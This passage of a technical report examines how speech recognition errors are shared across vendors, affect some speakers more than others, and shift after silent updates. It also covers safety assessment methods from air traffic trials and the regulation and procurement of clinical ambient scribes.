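A one-month trial would very probably reveal the troublesome words, but would probably miss the breakdown and give an error rate of 0.9%. If errors were independent, even 20 in one day would be unusual, so a hospital pharmacy with enough staff to correct 20 wrong entries could be badly unprepared for either pattern.

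One advantage of shared errors is that a single repair can remove them everywhere once somebody has found the fault, whereas people with separate bad habits must be corrected individually.

### A second recognizer as a check

A system can run two recognizers on the same audio and ask the user whenever they disagree. This catches errors only if the recognizers don't make the same ones. If each is wrong with probability p, then

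share of commands that both get wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at 5%, the result is 0.25% for independent errors and 2.15% for a correlation of 0.4. For 1,000 commands, that means:

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the main recognizer | 50 | 50 |
| Caught because the second one is right | 47.5 | 28.5 |
| Both wrong | 2.5 | 21.5 |
| Unnecessary questions because only the second one is wrong | 47.5 | 28.5 |

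At a correlation of 0.4, the second recognizer still catches more than half of the first one's errors. But a vendor who multiplies 5% by 5%, as if the errors were independent, would claim that both recognizers fail in only 2.5 of every 1,000 cases, when the actual figure is 21.5.

Two recognizers that both mishear a phrase may still disagree. If one writes "two five zero" and the other "two nine zero" for "two four zero", the mismatch still triggers a question to the user. A buyer should therefore run both products on the same recordings and count how often they write the same wrong critical word.

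The best measurements of joint failure come from Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They used results from IBM's, Google's and Microsoft's speech services on three collections of spoken digits and short commands. Multiplying the three error rates gives the share that all three would get wrong if their errors were independent:

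| Collection | Error rates of the three services | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (2,000 recordings) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| FLUENT (30,000) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1% |
| AMNIST (30,000) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% |

If the three services made errors independently, all three would be expected to fail on about one FLUENT recording, but they failed on around 300. The overlap also varied widely between datasets. The other two services both failed on 59% of the most accurate service's errors on DIGIT, but on only 13% of them on AMNIST. A general value of r therefore can't replace a test on the buyer's own words.

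These services date from 2020 to 2022. Some of the overlap must come from recordings that are difficult for any listener, but the reason matters little to someone who wants a second recognizer as a safeguard.

Improvements to individual products may do little to reduce the errors they share. Toups and colleagues looked at cases where one company's speech, text or image service had become more accurate. Inputs that its two competitors also got wrong made up 27% of the service's errors before it improved, but only 10% of the errors it fixed.

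Voting among several recognizers is also vulnerable to errors they share. ROVER, a classic method, aligns several transcripts and picks a word at each position, for example the most frequent one. *MOVER* (2025) explains that this relies on each system having different error patterns. If three products derive from Whisper, they can easily make the same mistake and outvote a fourth that transcribed the dose correctly.

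Agreement can still be good evidence when the models are independent. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) looked for places in European Parliament recordings where every model in a panel contradicted the official transcript in the same way. Human annotators had marked 93% of these as errors in the transcript. Parliamentary speeches are much easier to transcribe than a handover next to a siren, so the figure is weak evidence for trusting agreement in an ambulance.

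Ambient scribes need a separate check on the language model that writes the note. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two speech systems built on the same language model on sorting news stories by topic. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of these joint errors the transcription was correct, so a second recognizer could not have caught the mistake.

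Checking one language model's output with a different model helps less than one might hope, because the two often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. This agreement was more common between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from different companies. The two most accurate models may therefore be poorly suited to checking each other. Language models also tended to overrate less accurate models when grading their answers, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

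Recognizers that share inputs can also share errors. Two excellent recognizers using the same microphone will both miss a word drowned out by a siren, and a radar list that omits the right callsign can mislead both. A check based on other evidence, such as the barcode on a drug or the altitude the pilot has selected, avoids these weaknesses.

### Speakers whom every product serves badly

A person misunderstood by one speech recognizer can try another, but this won't help if the others fail too. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. All five services did worse for Black speakers, and the average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

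Those products are now out of date, but newer models show the same pattern. Speech Technology's *Minorities More Vulnerable to Speech Recognition Inaccuracy* reports on a later Georgia Tech and Stanford University study of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper. All three transcribed Standard American English significantly better than African-American Vernacular English, Spanglish and Chicano English.

The most relevant recent test for emergency services is about street names. For *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (2026), Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues recorded 78 people in the United States saying "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco boulevards. They ran the 2,262 recordings through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft, and accepted any spelling that sounded right, such as "Caesar" for "Cesar". On average, the models got 44% of the names wrong, although Together AI's post about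 the same research, *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), gives 39%. Whisper Large had a word error rate of 14% on these recordings but got 27% of the street names wrong.

Accuracy was 64% for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for people with other primary languages. All four companies' models showed a gap, so it isn't specific to one vendor. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 19 speakers in the first group and 10 in the second.

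A complete list of the 29 streets raised average accuracy only to 76% among the models that accept instructions. So a model confuses some names that sound alike even when it has a list of all the possible answers.

To estimate the consequences, Zhou and colleagues looked up Whisper Base's transcripts in Google Maps, which can repair small spelling mistakes. The locations it returned were on average 1.26 miles from the right ones for English-only speakers and 2.4 miles for speakers with other primary languages, or about 5 and 10 minutes of driving in San Francisco traffic. These averages exclude the 9% of recordings for which Google Maps found no location. They also come from one small, older model, so a dispatcher with a better recognizer would see fewer wrong locations.

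The team reduced these errors by training Whisper Base on fewer than 1,000 synthetic clips of street names. To make the clips, they used a voice-cloning program that gives English words a foreign pronunciation when they appear in a foreign sentence. They generated sentences such as "Estoy en Washington" in 16 languages and extracted the street names. On the real recordings, accuracy rose by 116% in relative terms for people whose primary languages didn't include English, and by 60% for those with English and another primary language. (The abstract attributes the 60% gain to the wrong group.) A relative gain of 116% would raise an accuracy of 30% to about 65%.

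Most of this gain depended on training with the right names. When the team trained the model on other street names instead, overall accuracy rose only from a little over 40% to 46%. A dispatch service would therefore need to train the model on the name of every street in its area, which is feasible because cities publish lists of their streets. The same method might work for drug names, but the team didn't test this.

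Names may be less of a problem in quiet surroundings. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of dictation systems, every system wrote names correctly less often than other words, but on quiet English recordings no system had a gap clearly larger than chance would explain. The names in those recordings included common ones such as Maria and Notion, however, which are probably easier to recognize than Junipero Serra.

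The largest test across vendors comes from India. Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Voice of India*, collected 536 hours of unscripted conversation from 36,691 people in 15 languages and ran it through 14 systems. Because Indian languages often allow several spellings of a word, the scoring accepted any valid one. These are some of the resulting WERs for Hindi and two related languages with fewer resources:

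| System | Hindi | Chhattisgarhi | Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | 17.6% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 6.8% | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.7% | 20.3% | 23.5% |
| Deepgram Nova 3 | 13.0% | 42.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9% | 45.2% | 49.0% |

Every system did worse in Bhojpuri than in Hindi, including the one from Sarvam, an Indian company. Gemini made fewer than half as many errors in Bhojpuri as Deepgram or GPT-4o Transcribe, so the choice of product still matters a lot. Some systems have no Bhojpuri setting, so the testers had to use an instruction or the Hindi setting, which explains part of the gap.

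WER also varied widely by location, from about 4% in one district to 44% in another, averaged over four systems. For Chhattisgarhi speakers who had moved to Tamil Nadu, in the south, it reached 55% to 65%. Short utterances were harder to recognize, which is a problem for spoken commands. Amazon's WER was 10.45% for recordings longer than five seconds and 18.74% for those under two.

The scoring may hide some shared errors. When at least four systems wrote a quiet word that the human transcript lacked, Bhogale and colleagues made that word optional, so systems were not penalized for including it. Often the human had probably missed a real word, but a hallucination shared by four systems would also have counted as correct.

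### When an update changes the errors

Many recognizers run on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can replace the model without anyone at the hospital noticing. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, sent the same recordings to commercial services in spring 2020 and spring 2021. IBM's speech service had become 7% less accurate on spoken digits, largely because it wrote "five" for "four" more often, a mistake that in air traffic control would turn flight level 240 into 250.

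Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 combinations of service and test collection, which covered text and images as well as speech. Google's accuracy on another collection of spoken digits changed by more than 20 points. The team compared only two dates, so the results don't show whether a change was sudden or gradual.

Drug names provide a similar comparison. For *Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?*, researchers recorded people saying the 50 most dispensed medications in the United States and played the recordings to three voice assistants in 2019. Palanica and Fossat (2021), in *Medication Name Comprehension of Intelligent Virtual Assistants*, played the same recordings again two years later. The share of names the assistants understood was:

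| Assistant | Brand names, 2019 | Brand names, 2021 | Generic names, 2019 | Generic names, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 91.8% | 86.0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Apple Siri | 58.5% | 78.4% | 51.2% | 75.0% |
| Amazon Alexa | 54.6% | 64.2% | 45.5% | 66.7% |

Siri and Alexa improved greatly, while Google Assistant seems to have become worse at brand names and stayed the same on generic names. Slightly different playback conditions could explain some of Google's drop, but they are unlikely to explain gains of 20 points. Most updates to a recognizer probably do more good than harm, so refusing them all isn't safe.

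An update can also make a confidence threshold unsuitable. According to *HAPI* (2022), which tracked commercial services, confidence scores may change even when the outputs don't. If correct commands used to score 0.95 and now score 0.88, a system with a threshold of 0.9 asks users to repeat them. If the scores rise instead, more errors pass without warning.

The language model in an ambient scribe is another source of change. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023) tested combinations of models and written instructions on text classification before and after updates, and accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations. In one combination, accuracy rose by 7.7%, but 1.8% of the previously correct answers became wrong. A vendor's update can therefore improve a scribe's notes on average and still introduce errors that its users have never seen.

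### Why local reports miss the pattern

Suppose an update makes a recognizer write the wrong drug in one of every 200 dictations of a certain name. It runs in 500 clinics, each of which dictates that name 20 times a month, and staff notice and report one error in ten. Then the numbers are:

| | One clinic | All 500 clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries per month | 0.1 | 50 |
| Reports per month | 0.01 | 5 |

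A single clinic would file a report about once every eight years, and would reasonably blame unclear speech or a typo. Someone who received five reports from different clinics about the same pair of drugs in the month after an update would have reason to suspect the update.

Public collections of AI incidents aren't suited to finding errors that many users share. The OECD's monitor, for example, depends on media reports (OECD, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, 2026). It recorded that iPhones were writing "Trump" when people dictated "racist", an error that users had spread widely on TikTok and Apple had acknowledged (OECD, *iPhone Voice Recognition Error Transcribes 'Racist' as 'Trump'*, 2025). Writing "metformin" for "metoprolol" is far more dangerous, but such a monitor could miss it because it is far less likely to go viral.

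The monitor also covers the Indian benchmark, but OECD's *Global AI Speech Recognition Models Fail Indian Languages, Impacting Critical Services* (2026) classes it as a hazard because no harm had been reported. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counts 109 new entries in the AI Incident Database, another public collection, from February to April 2026 for all kinds of AI. The invented drug fault alone would cause 150 wrong entries in three months.

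A useful pool of error reports would need more detail than a news story provides. Each report should include the words spoken, the words written, the product, the versions of the recognizer and language model, the microphone, and the speaker's language or accent. The pool would also need the number of dictations at each site, so that ten reports from a product with a million users are not treated the same as ten from a product with a thousand.

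Pooled reports still depend on someone noticing the error, and silent errors are hard to notice. Vendors could also count users' corrections. If doctors at many sites start changing metformin to metoprolol in the week after an update, the vendor can see the problem without a formal report. Correction logs contain patient data, so hospitals would have to agree to this use, and errors that no doctor corrects would not appear in them.

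### Controlling updates

Keeping the same model version prevents unexpected changes, provided the language model, its instructions and the noise suppression stay the same as well as the recognizer. It also preserves every known fault, and a recognizer that never changes won't be updated with the names of new drugs. Vendors also eventually stop supporting old versions. Keeping the same version is therefore most useful for gaining time to test the next one.

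In a regression test, the service runs a private set of recordings of its critical words through the old and new versions of the speech recogniser. It should count new errors separately from corrected ones. Suppose the old version gets 100 of 2,000 recordings wrong and the new one gets 80 wrong. The new version may have corrected 60 errors and introduced 40. If most of those 40 transcribe "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams", the service should reject the new version despite its lower error rate.

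The recordings need to cover all the groups that use the system. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) trained Whisper further on British speech for use in public services. It found that the new models corrected some of the original's errors but introduced new ones.

Regression tests find large changes more easily than rare errors. The service needs about 600 recordings of a word to have a 95% chance of seeing a confusion that occurs one time in 200. If it pays for each call to a recognizer, it can save money by testing uncertain words more often than easy ones. Chen and colleagues needed up to 90% fewer calls with such a method than with random sampling.

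Running the new version in the background can provide far more material. Users continue to see the old version's output while the new one processes the same audio, and a person listens to the recordings where the two disagree about a critical word. In the example with 500 clinics, 10,000 dictations of the drug name per month would produce about 50 such disagreements, and none of the new version's errors would enter a record. This method requires extra computing power and permission to process the audio twice, and it can't reveal faults that both versions share.

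Staged updates limit the damage from faults that the tests miss. If 25 of the 500 clinics receive the new version first, the drug fault causes 2.5 wrong entries a month instead of 50. But if staff report one error in ten, those clinics would send only one report every four months, so a vendor who waits two weeks for complaints would almost certainly continue the rollout. The early clinics need active checks, such as comparing a sample of notes with the audio, and a way to return to the old version the same day.

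## Deciding whether a system is safe enough to use

Every recognizer makes mistakes, so a service has to work out how often one would go unnoticed and affect a patient or an aircraft, and whether that is rare enough. Safety engineers do this in a fixed order. They list the hazards, set a tolerable rate for each, estimate the actual rate, add safeguards where it is too high, test the result, and keep measuring once the system is in use.

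The best-documented example is the 2023 assessment by Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues for the European air traffic research program SESAR, which included the Vienna radar trials described earlier.

### Listing the hazards

The team began with four uses of the recognizer. It could highlight the aircraft whose pilot is speaking, highlight the aircraft that the controller is speaking to, list the controller's commands in a separate window, or fill in the radar label. For each use, they drew a diagram of what passes between the people and the programs, then went through it step by step with experts and asked what could go wrong. This produced eight hazards, grouped here with some of the requirements that followed:

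| Hazard | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Callsign or command appears late | Callsign within 1 second of the end of the transmission, other output within 2 seconds in 99.9% of cases |
| No aircraft highlighted (one hazard for pilots' speech, one for controllers') | The display highlights every callsign recognized with enough confidence |
| Wrong aircraft highlighted (again one hazard for each) | No highlight for doubtful callsigns; fewer than 5% of pilots' commands and 2.5% of controllers' commands wrong |
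| Controller's command missed | More than 85% of controllers' commands recognized; manual entry possible |
| Wrong command shown, or one that nobody gave | Buttons to reject or correct it; a way to switch the recognizer off |
| Command shown for the wrong aircraft | The same accuracy limits, plus the monitoring tools that controllers already have |

The list describes failures as the controller would see them, because the same failure can have many causes. To find the causes, the team worked backwards from each hazard and then forwards from each component. The forward analysis showed that a recognizer that predicts a controller's next commands is more likely to miss an unusual instruction, because it normally can't recognize a command it hasn't predicted. The team therefore limited failed predictions to 10%, and also to half the share of commands that the system fails to recognize, which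 would be 3.75% at a recognition rate of 92.5%.

### Setting a tolerable rate

SESAR's risk scheme assigns a maximum frequency to each level of severity:

| Worst credible effect | Maximum per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Accident | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Serious incident | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Major incident | 1 in 100,000 |
| Significant incident | 1 in 1,000 |
| No immediate effect on safety | No limit |

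Three controllers, together with designers and safety experts, rated the eight hazards in a workshop. They judged that none had a significant effect on safety, because controllers already deal with missing and wrong labels and have tools that warn them of conflicts. The hazards therefore received no numerical safety limit. A system is acceptable to use if it meets the 2.5% limit for wrong commands, which was based on what controllers need to do their work rather than on a tolerable number of incidents.

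The low rating is questionable for wrongly highlighted aircraft. In the team's own analysis, a controller looks at the highlighted aircraft and gives it a clearance meant for the one that called, which could send it on the wrong path. Readback and the warning tools would probably catch most such mistakes, but the team can't establish how many from a workshop. Anyone who rates a hazard as harmless should write down which safeguard makes it harmless, so that someone can test that safeguard.

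The rating also depends on who or what uses the output. A wrong altitude in a label that only the controller reads is less dangerous than the same wrong altitude in a program that triggers alarms. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues point out that combining speech recognition with such programs may need a separate assessment.

### Two opposite accuracy targets

The two trials in the assessment set very different accuracy targets. The Spanish air navigation provider ENAIRE and its partners wanted almost no wrong callsigns, and accepted that their system would recognize only 50% to 85% of all callsigns. The system highlighted an aircraft only if it had recognized the complete callsign and found it in the flight plans. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Austro Control aimed to recognize over 97% of callsigns and get under 1% wrong.

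The cautious system showed no wrong callsigns in its tests. But the two controllers who tried it said it missed too many to rely on, and that they would accept an occasional wrong callsign if it missed fewer. The Austrian trials had a callsign error rate of 0.6%, or one in 165.

The better target depends on how much worse a wrong highlight is than a missing one. For 1,000 callsigns, the cautious system at its best would leave 150 without a highlight and get none wrong. A system that just met the other target would leave 20 without a highlight and get 10 wrong. If a wrong highlight is w times as bad as a missing one, the two are equal when

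150 = 20 + 10 × w

which gives w = 13. If a wrong highlight is worse than that, the cautious system is the safer choice. At a recognition rate of 50%, w rises to 48. The controllers' preference is good evidence of what is convenient to work with, but two people in a few simulator runs are unlikely to experience the rare case in which a wrong highlight leads to a wrong clearance.

### Estimating the rate of undetected errors

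Suppose the users of a voice system give 200 commands an hour. The recognizer gets 1% wrong, 30% of those errors are critical, and the users miss 20% of the critical ones. Then

200 × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12

undetected critical errors occur per hour, or one in about eight hours. That is roughly one per shift, from a recognizer that a vendor could truthfully advertise as 99% accurate.

The vendor can usually supply only the 1%. To find the share of errors that are critical, the service has to trace errors to the actions they change. To find the share that users miss, it has to watch people use the system in their real work. Few services do this, although the share missed affects the result as much as the 1% does. Controllers in the Vienna trials left about half of the recognizer's failures uncorrected. If users also miss half of the critical errors, the rate rises to 0.3 per hour, or about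 one every three hours.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one describes the same errors as the figure before it. The 20% must be the share missed among critical errors, in the conditions in which those errors occur. In practice, each figure tends to come from a separate test, and the conditions that cause errors may also make them more serious and harder to notice. An invented ambulance service has nine quiet hours for every noisy one:

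| | Quiet hours | Noisy hours | Average over ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands wrong | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Share of errors that are critical | 25% | 75% | 30% |
| Share of critical errors missed | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| Undetected critical errors per hour | 0.04 | 5.4 | 0.57 |

The three averages are the same as in the first calculation, so their product is again 0.12. The actual rate is almost five times as high, because nearly all the undetected errors occur in the noisy hour. The service should therefore calculate the rate for each condition in its test grid before averaging.

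### Adding safeguards

The same calculation can run backwards from the tolerable rate. If the service accepts one undetected critical error in 1,000 hours, and the other figures stay the same, the recognizer may get only

0.001 / (200 × 0.3 × 0.2)

of the commands wrong, or one in 12,000. The system in the Vienna trials got about one label command in 40 wrong, so waiting for a better recognizer isn't a realistic plan.

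Adding a safeguard reduces the rate more. Suppose users must confirm each command with a button, and they then catch 99% of critical errors instead of 80%. The rate of uncaught critical errors falls from 0.12 to 0.006 per hour, or one in 167 hours, which is still six times the limit. The service could meet the limit by also removing entries such as doses and allergies from voice control, if these account for five sixths of the critical errors. Each safeguard needs its own test in the noisy hours, because the pressure that makes people miss an error on the screen can also make them press the button without reading.

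### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a vendor claims that critical errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 commands, and a test produces none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct commands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Supporting a limit of one error in 10,000 commands requires 30,000 commands without an error. After 1,000 commands without an error, the true rate could still be one in 333. If one error occurs, the upper limit is about 4.7/n, where n is the total number of commands, so the service would need about 47,000 commands to support the same claim.

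Requiring a test with no errors can also reject good systems. A recognizer needs an error rate nearly 30 times lower than the limit to have a 90% chance of getting through 30,000 commands without an error. A larger test that allows a few errors is fairer, provided the service sets the number allowed in advance. Otherwise a vendor can repeat the test until its system passes.

All these numbers assume independent trials. When 100 people record 300 phrases each, the phrases share voices, accents and often rooms. A rough correction divides the number of recordings by

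1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of recordings per speaker and r is the correlation between errors for the same speaker. With r at 0.05, the divisor is about 16, and the 30,000 recordings are worth fewer than 1,900 independent ones. The upper limit is then about one in 630 instead of one in 10,000. More phrases from the same people hardly help, because with this correlation 100 speakers can never be worth more than 100/0.05 = 2,000 independent trials. If 3,000 people record ten phrases each, the same 30,000 recordings are worth about 20,700. Shared noise conditions and microphones reduce the number in the same way.

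### What the air traffic trials can support

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues conclude that speech recognition doesn't increase safety risks and is ready for industrial development. The best support for this is that the controllers in Vienna ended up with far fewer wrong or missing labels using speech recognition than with manual entry. The comparison is fair because the same controllers handled comparable traffic both ways.

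The runs with speech recognition lasted only 14 hours, so they provide little evidence about rare, dangerous events. Even if each controller had 15 aircraft on the radar at all times (a generous guess), that would be 210 flight hours. If nothing dangerous happened, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous events would be 3/210, or one per 70 flight hours. The most lenient limit in SESAR's scheme is one per 1,000 flight hours. The Spanish simulation had only two controllers, although the team added recordings of real traffic to measure accuracy. The claim that risk doesn't increase therefore rests mainly on the workshop's ratings.

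The system also met its requirements less clearly than the paper suggests. About 2.4% of label commands were wrong, just under the 2.5% limit. But with about 12,600 such commands, the 95% upper confidence bound is around 2.6%, even assuming the commands were independent. Of all 17,100 commands, including those that don't appear on a label, 2.8% were wrong. In the Spanish trial, a callsign at the start of a transmission, where controllers normally say it, took up to 3 seconds to appear, which the controllers found too slow.

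Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study long-term use, and that they assessed noise, accents and radio interference only as they happened to occur in the trials. They also say that each site needs its own investigation.

The Frankfurt trials used a different method, described in *Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2023). Before the trials, experts rated each possible failure on ten-step scales for severity, likelihood and the chance that someone would notice it in time, and combined the ratings into a risk number. Then 14 controllers guided simulated aircraft on the apron, the area where aircraft park and taxi, in 29 half-hour runs, each with as much traffic as the airport can realistically expect in a full hour.

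No failure scored high enough to require a countermeasure, so the system carried out every plausible command without confirmation. The controllers needed less than a sixth of the manual entries. The team still added a one-click undo for transferring an aircraft to another controller, because after a mistaken transfer the system would discard all further commands to that aircraft.

Kleinert and colleagues give two reasons for the low risk. Apron controllers aren't responsible for runways, where aircraft move faster and mistakes do more harm, and the simulated system raised no automatic alarms. The researchers expect a different result where either condition changes. Many airports will add such alarms because European rules require more alerting functions on the ground. If a system warns of aircraft that leave their assigned route, a misheard route can cause a false alarm or hide a real deviation,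 so a service can't reuse the Frankfurt analysis for that system.

The headline accuracy figures also describe a system that the controllers didn't use:

| | Live in the trials | Reprocessed later | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 5.0% | 3.1% | None |
| Commands recognized | 88.7% | 91.8% | Over 90% |
| Callsigns recognized | 95.2% | 97.4% | Over 97% |

The live system did not receive the signal from the controllers' transmit buttons, so it estimated from the sound when each transmission began and ended, and sometimes split one in the wrong place. The team later divided the recordings correctly and ran them again, and only the results of this second run met the targets. The problem is probably easy to fix, because real control rooms have that signal, but an acceptance test should still count only the results the installed system produced.

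Kleinert and colleagues suggest shadow mode as a next step, in which the system processes real traffic without affecting operations while experts watch its output. This is also the easiest way to collect large samples. At 200 commands an hour, one workstation produces 30,000 commands in 150 hours, although checking them against the audio takes more work than collecting them.

### Who checks the system before it is used

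In European air traffic control, the law requires a safety assessment before new technology goes into operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has added guidance for AI, with levels that depend on how much the machine does. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues place their system in Level 2A of the 2023 guidance, which covers cooperation between a person and an AI system. They didn't assess the trustworthiness of the AI, and they note that the safety assessment must continue with operational data once the system is in service.

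British hospitals get less help from the regulator. In July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decided that an ambient scribe counts as a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or if it orders tests without review, but not if it only transcribes, summarizes, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review (*Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, 2026).

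Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what its manufacturer says it is for. In the MHRA's examples, a scribe that summarizes consultations is not a device, but an identical scribe is one if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A buyer therefore cannot infer from the classification how often the scribe gets a drug name wrong.

MHRA (2026) describes this as a clarification that leaves the law unchanged. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* says it does change practice, because suppliers previously had to register their products as Class I devices, the lowest class, to join the NHS list of scribes. The College objects that clinicians and hospitals will now bear more of the responsibility for errors. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint, that doctors must judge the accuracy of products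 they have not been trained to assess.

The industry association techUK, in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), calls the earlier classification a cautious interim measure and notes that NHS buyers may still demand it. Demanding Class I registration wouldn't replace a test, because only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body. The objection about responsibility is stronger than the objection about losing the label, because nobody has taken over measuring accuracy for all buyers. Stanciuc counts 27 scribes in use in England, and it would make little sense for every hospital to test them separately.

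NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, assigns the remaining duties to hospital boards. They must make sure that users review the output before relying on it, that staff know how to report incidents, and that someone monitors the risks. Contracts should give the hospital the right to check performance, including when the supplier updates its AI model. These rules may change again, since the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September, sets out recommendations for a future framework.

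United States law makes a similar distinction. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative support software from the definition of a medical device, along with some decision support software whose reasoning a clinician can check independently. A scribe that only documents the visit generally falls outside the device rules, so American buyers also have to do much of the testing. The Veterans Health Administration's comparison of 11 scribes shows that a large health care provider can run its own blinded test.

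A central purchase can go wrong, as one did in Ontario. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 scribes for doctors. In the two simulated consultations mentioned earlier, medical evaluators found a wrong drug in the notes from 12 products and made-up information in the notes from 9. The notes from 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

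The agency approved all 20 because accuracy was worth only 20 of 530 points, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. The pass mark was 371 points overall, with no minimum for any single criterion, so a scribe could score zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still pass. Vendors also produced the notes on their own premises and only had to declare that they hadn't edited them. They could have run the recordings through the scribe several times and submitted the best result.

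Even with better scoring, two consultations would have been too few. A scribe that made no errors in either could still make errors in up to 78% of consultations, by the same 95% limit as above (the 3/n shortcut doesn't work for such a small n).

According to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, the minister responsible replied that the errors came up during testing and that doctors oversee the notes, and officials said they knew of no harm to patients of the roughly 5,000 physicians who use scribes. Finding the errors in testing would be reassuring if it had led the agency to reject any of these products. The lack of known harm is weak evidence, since unnoticed errors go unreported. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research group, considers the inaccuracies manageable if purchasing is disciplined and people review the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario found that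 neither condition was ensured, because the scribes weren't required to make doctors confirm that they had checked a note.

Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases and to consider live demonstrations. It rejected the recommendation to give accuracy and security more weight. A minimum score matters more than extra weight, because a vendor can offset a low score on even a heavily weighted criterion with points for something else.

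### What to log

A service can't investigate an error if it has stored only the final text. For each command or note, it should keep:

- the original audio, for as long as privacy rules allow
- the recognizer's first transcript, before any other program changed it
- the command or note produced from it, and what the user finally accepted
- the confidence scores and any list of expected words
- the versions of the recognizer, language model and noise suppression
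- the microphone, place and noise level
- whether a person confirmed the entry or a timer accepted it

The service can also use these records to repair old entries. If a version turns out to confuse two drugs, staff can search for every entry from that version that contains either drug.

A rise in user corrections is a quick warning signal. Suppose users normally correct 4 of 200 entries an hour. If the corrections are independent, 12 or more in one hour would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 hours, so a count that high is a good reason to look for a fault. Hours with a siren need their own threshold. A fall in corrections is harder to interpret, because it can mean the recognizer has improved or people have stopped checking.

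To find errors that nobody corrected, someone has to compare a random sample of entries with the audio. If 600 critical entries contain no error, the upper limit on the error rate is one in 200, and each further error-free batch lowers it. After an update, the count has to start again. The Ontario auditor follows up after two and five years, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. That is far too slow for software that may change several times a year.

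### When to fall back to manual entry

The service should decide before launch what will make it stop using voice entry, because in the middle of a busy shift people tend to carry on with whatever mostly works. For example:

| Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|
| Output stops or arrives later than the limit | Manual entry at once |
| Noise exceeds the highest level tested | Manual entry for critical items |
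| The radar list or drug list is missing or out of date | No automatic matching; the user selects the aircraft or drug |
| Corrections jump above the threshold | Manual entry for the affected items until someone has checked the audio |
| The vendor changes a component without notice | The previous version, or manual entry until the tests are complete |
| Two sites report the same critical confusion | No voice entry for that item at any site |

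The user must also know when the system has recognized nothing. In Frankfurt, the display showed controllers when the system had found no command in a transmission, so that they could enter the information themselves, according to an earlier paper on the project by Kleinert, Shetty and colleagues, *Apron Controller Support by Integration of Automatic Speech Recognition*.

Returning to manual entry when a recognizer fails takes time that people may not have. In the Vienna simulations, manual label entry took up a quarter of the controllers' time. If the recognizer fails in heavy traffic, each controller suddenly has to make room for that work again. A control center that has increased its traffic because of the time saved may no longer be able to work safely by hand. It needs a plan to reduce traffic or bring in a second controller, and its staff need regular practice without the recognizer.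 An ambulance service has the same problem if new crew members have never filled in the record by hand.
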